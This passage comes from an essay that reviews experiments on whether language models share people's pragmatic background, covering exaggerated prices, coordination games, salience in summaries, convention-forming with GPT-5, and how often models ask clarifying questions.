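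Correlations of this size account for less than a fifth of the variation. Still, these models were far weaker than current ones, and nobody had trained them on implicatures. The test was made somewhat easier by the words "but not", which marked a contrast and excluded "some but not all", the alternative that causes the symmetry problem.

### Knowing the price of a kettle

A model can also have the right background and fail to use it. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, repeated Kao and colleagues' experiment on exaggerated prices with three models from 2024. They asked separately what kettles, watches and laptops usually cost, when a buyer would find the price too high, and what a speaker meant by a stated price. The table shows how well each model's answers correlated with people's:

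| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prices | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Which prices seem too high | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| What the speaker meant | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| What the speaker meant, after a worked example | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The models had learned roughly what people know about prices but tended to interpret the speaker literally. A worked example of an RSA model's reasoning helped two of them a good deal. Prompts that mentioned only the speaker's goals, or only the usual prices, helped about as much, so the example may have helped more by pointing to relevant information than by showing how to reason.

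These models had the opposite problem to the learner in the presupposition argument, who can reason but has nothing to reason from. Models have improved a great deal since 2024 and may no longer have this problem.

### What stands out to a model

Games in which players must match without communicating are a more direct test of shared salience. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people in the United States and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a month and nine other things. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some players could give any answer they liked, while others had to match a partner of their own kind:

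| Pair | Agreement when just picking | Agreement when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% |

Models are evidently very good at matching each other's answers, but the reply from learned priors depends on their matching people's answers, and the results on that are mixed. When trying to match, people and models had the same favourite answer on only 4 of the 12 topics (blue, rose, pizza and honesty). On other topics, for example, people preferred New York, Ford and the square, while models preferred Paris, Toyota and the circle.

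Comparing only favourite answers understates how well the models matched people, because on seven of the other eight topics the models' favourite was people's second choice. The published frequencies of the most common answers imply that a randomly chosen person and model would have matched about 30% of the time, almost as often as two people. The models could have done better, since a partner who always gave people's favourite answer would have matched 49% of the time. The models were also trying to match other models. Telling them that their partner was a person hardly changed how often they agreed with each other, though it might have changed which answers they gave.

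When the task was to choose a month, people trying to match most often chose November, probably because they took part on 24 November. Most of the models' answers were January. January may be the month that usually stands out, but the models' instructions didn't mention the date, which every human player knew and could expect the others to know.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found more differences of this kind using questions that people in Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. Their main analysis covers open models such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-oss-120B. In one question, the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number among the options.

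Another set of options was Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other's choices favoured Florida by a large margin, while models tended to choose the first option. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. The models then agreed with each other at least about as well as people did, but a person paired with a model would usually have failed to match it.

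Sometimes the models had the right background but needed a cue to use it. People asked to pick the same time of the week as a partner overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, but models split between two answers. When the models were told that they and their partner were both from Nottingham, they chose Saturday night almost every time. Giving GPT-oss more time to reason brought no clear improvement. Its longer reasoning often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a randomly ordered list.

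Models also have to judge which information matters. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 13 models, none newer than 2024, summarised technical texts in 10 to 200 words. The study treats the information a model keeps in its shortest summaries as most salient to that model. By that measure, the models were very consistent but matched the ratings of 18 human experts only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35 at best. For example, three physicians all gave the highest rating to a trial's significant statistical results, which the models mostly left out of summaries shorter than 100 words. Asking GPT-4o directly what was important gave a better match, with a correlation of 0.53.

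The experts didn't agree much among themselves either. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics papers. Some subjects may have no single human ranking for a model to learn.

### Talking to a person about odd shapes

Conversation gives a model the chance to make up for a poor first guess. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this with a game much like Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's. Partners took turns to describe ten abstract figures, and after every turn both saw which figure was meant and which one the listener had chosen. Each figure came up five times. The model was GPT-5, as it stood in October 2025:

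| Pair | Correct in the first round | Correct in the last round | Words per description in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

People mostly said what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly described the triangles and squares that made it up. With human partners, GPT-5 also failed to favour descriptions that had already worked.

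Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as brief as people's, and it began to reuse successful descriptions. Its accuracy with human partners improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs.

This is close to what the presupposition argument predicts. Two copies of GPT-5 could tell the figures apart and settle on names for them almost perfectly, and people could do both too. But a person and GPT-5 did much worse together, even with constant feedback and a common language. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of interpreting what they see before they can build on each other's descriptions. The result weakens the reply from learned priors more than the focal-point games do, because here the model was working with people and had 50 turns to adapt.

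### Whether models ask

A model that doesn't know what somebody means can ask. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how often this happens in real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat, after work in 2024 had found models poor at establishing common ground. Models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns and users in 6%, but human assistants in a comparison set also did so in only 2% of theirs.

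Other differences are harder to explain by the assistant's role. Users reworded or corrected their requests in about 23% of their messages to models, compared with 7% of messages to human assistants. Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The comparison is rough because the two sets of conversations involved somewhat different tasks.

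Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 real requests, some of which needed a clarifying question, some a follow-up question and some just an answer. Models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation responded appropriately 23% of the time. They did so on 96% of the requests that needed only an answer and on about 2% of the rest, so a model that never asked anything would have scored about the same overall.

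When a separate program flagged the requests that called for a question, the small model Llama 3.1 8B raised its score to 54%. The model could evidently ask questions but was bad at recognising when they were needed.

The difficulty remained in 2026. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models trained to follow instructions often settle on one reading of an unclear request and give a confident wrong answer. When prompted to ask for clarification, the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar tendency toward safe, generic questions in agents that use software tools. *LHAW* (2026) measures the problem in long tasks by removing details from an agent's instructions, letting the agent ask for them, and recording how often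 it asks and how much each question improves the result.

Li and colleagues train models to ask better questions by rewarding useful replies. If $x$ is the request, $r$ the user's reply and $y$ the correct answer, the reward for a question depends on a comparison of this kind:

$$\text{gain}=\ln P(y\mid x,r)-\ln P(y\mid x)$$

A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a gain of about 1.4, while one that leaves it at 0.2 gives none. A second reward teaches the model when to ask, using labels that mark each request as ambiguous or not. Every training example therefore needs a correct answer and a judgement about ambiguity. The method can extend people's judgements of what is unclear to new requests, but it needs people to supply those judgements first.

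### Concepts the model may not share

A model can generate questions only about distinctions it makes. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a learner that ignores those concepts will misread their values. Suppose a visitor walks along a busy road because she mistakes the footpath beside it for a private drive. A robot that assumes she knows it is a footpath may infer that she prefers the road. The robot that assumed the shopper had seen both packets of peanuts made the same kind of mistake.

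They propose to fix this by inferring a person's concepts and values together, which should help the robot if its candidate concepts include "private drive". *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) suggests, from an experiment with 480 people, that such a match can make up for frequent errors. It compares machine teachers that differed in how often they were wrong and in how closely their similarity judgments matched the student's. A teacher that made no mistakes but had a match of only 0.3 got results similar to those of one that was wrong 40% of the time but had a match of 0.8. The effect was less regular in some conditions, where students seem to have had strong expectations about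 how the categories would be laid out.

None of this measures how well a language model's concepts match people's, so the evidence about hypothesis spaces is weaker than the evidence about alternatives or salience. The game with abstract figures suggests one mismatch, since GPT-5 divided the figures into shapes while people saw skaters and dancers.

### Average people and particular people

Even a model that matched people perfectly on average could misread an individual. If most teachers who hold up a ball and say a new word are naming the object, a model that has learned this will guess that the word means "ball" and will be wrong whenever a teacher is naming the colour.

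A defender of learned priors can answer that the average is only a starting point, and that a few lessons from a teacher who always names colours could outweigh it. A model can also use whatever it is told about a person, as the Nottingham questions showed. This answer is good in principle, but GPT-5 still lagged behind after 50 turns with each human partner, so in practice models may not adapt as well as an ideal learner would.

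A separate worry is that later training might change what models treat as relevant. After learning to predict text, most models are trained further on examples of good responses and on people's preferences between responses. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) is somewhat reassuring, because it found that models already had some skill at working out what speakers meant before this stage, and that the later training improved it.

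A model could get better at such tests and still learn to answer immediately when it should ask a question first. Shaikh and colleagues note that critics say the reward models used in training favour long responses. They add that models tend to follow instructions even without being trained to, perhaps because the text they were first trained on contains so many instructional articles. Later training may therefore not be the only cause of the problem, and Li and colleagues use more of it to correct the problem.

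Agreement on familiar cases is also weak evidence of agreement on new ones. A model may use "blue" just as people do in every sentence anyone has written and still apply it differently to a new kind of object. People can't rule this out for each other either, as the learner who called a green cup "tam" found, but their similar eyes and upbringings make it likely that they will apply a word to new cases in the same way. A model gets much of this background second-hand, from what people have written about it.

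Researchers can test new cases before anything important depends on them, as Jones and colleagues did with their figures. But the tests need human partners, because models may agree with each other on an answer that people would not choose.
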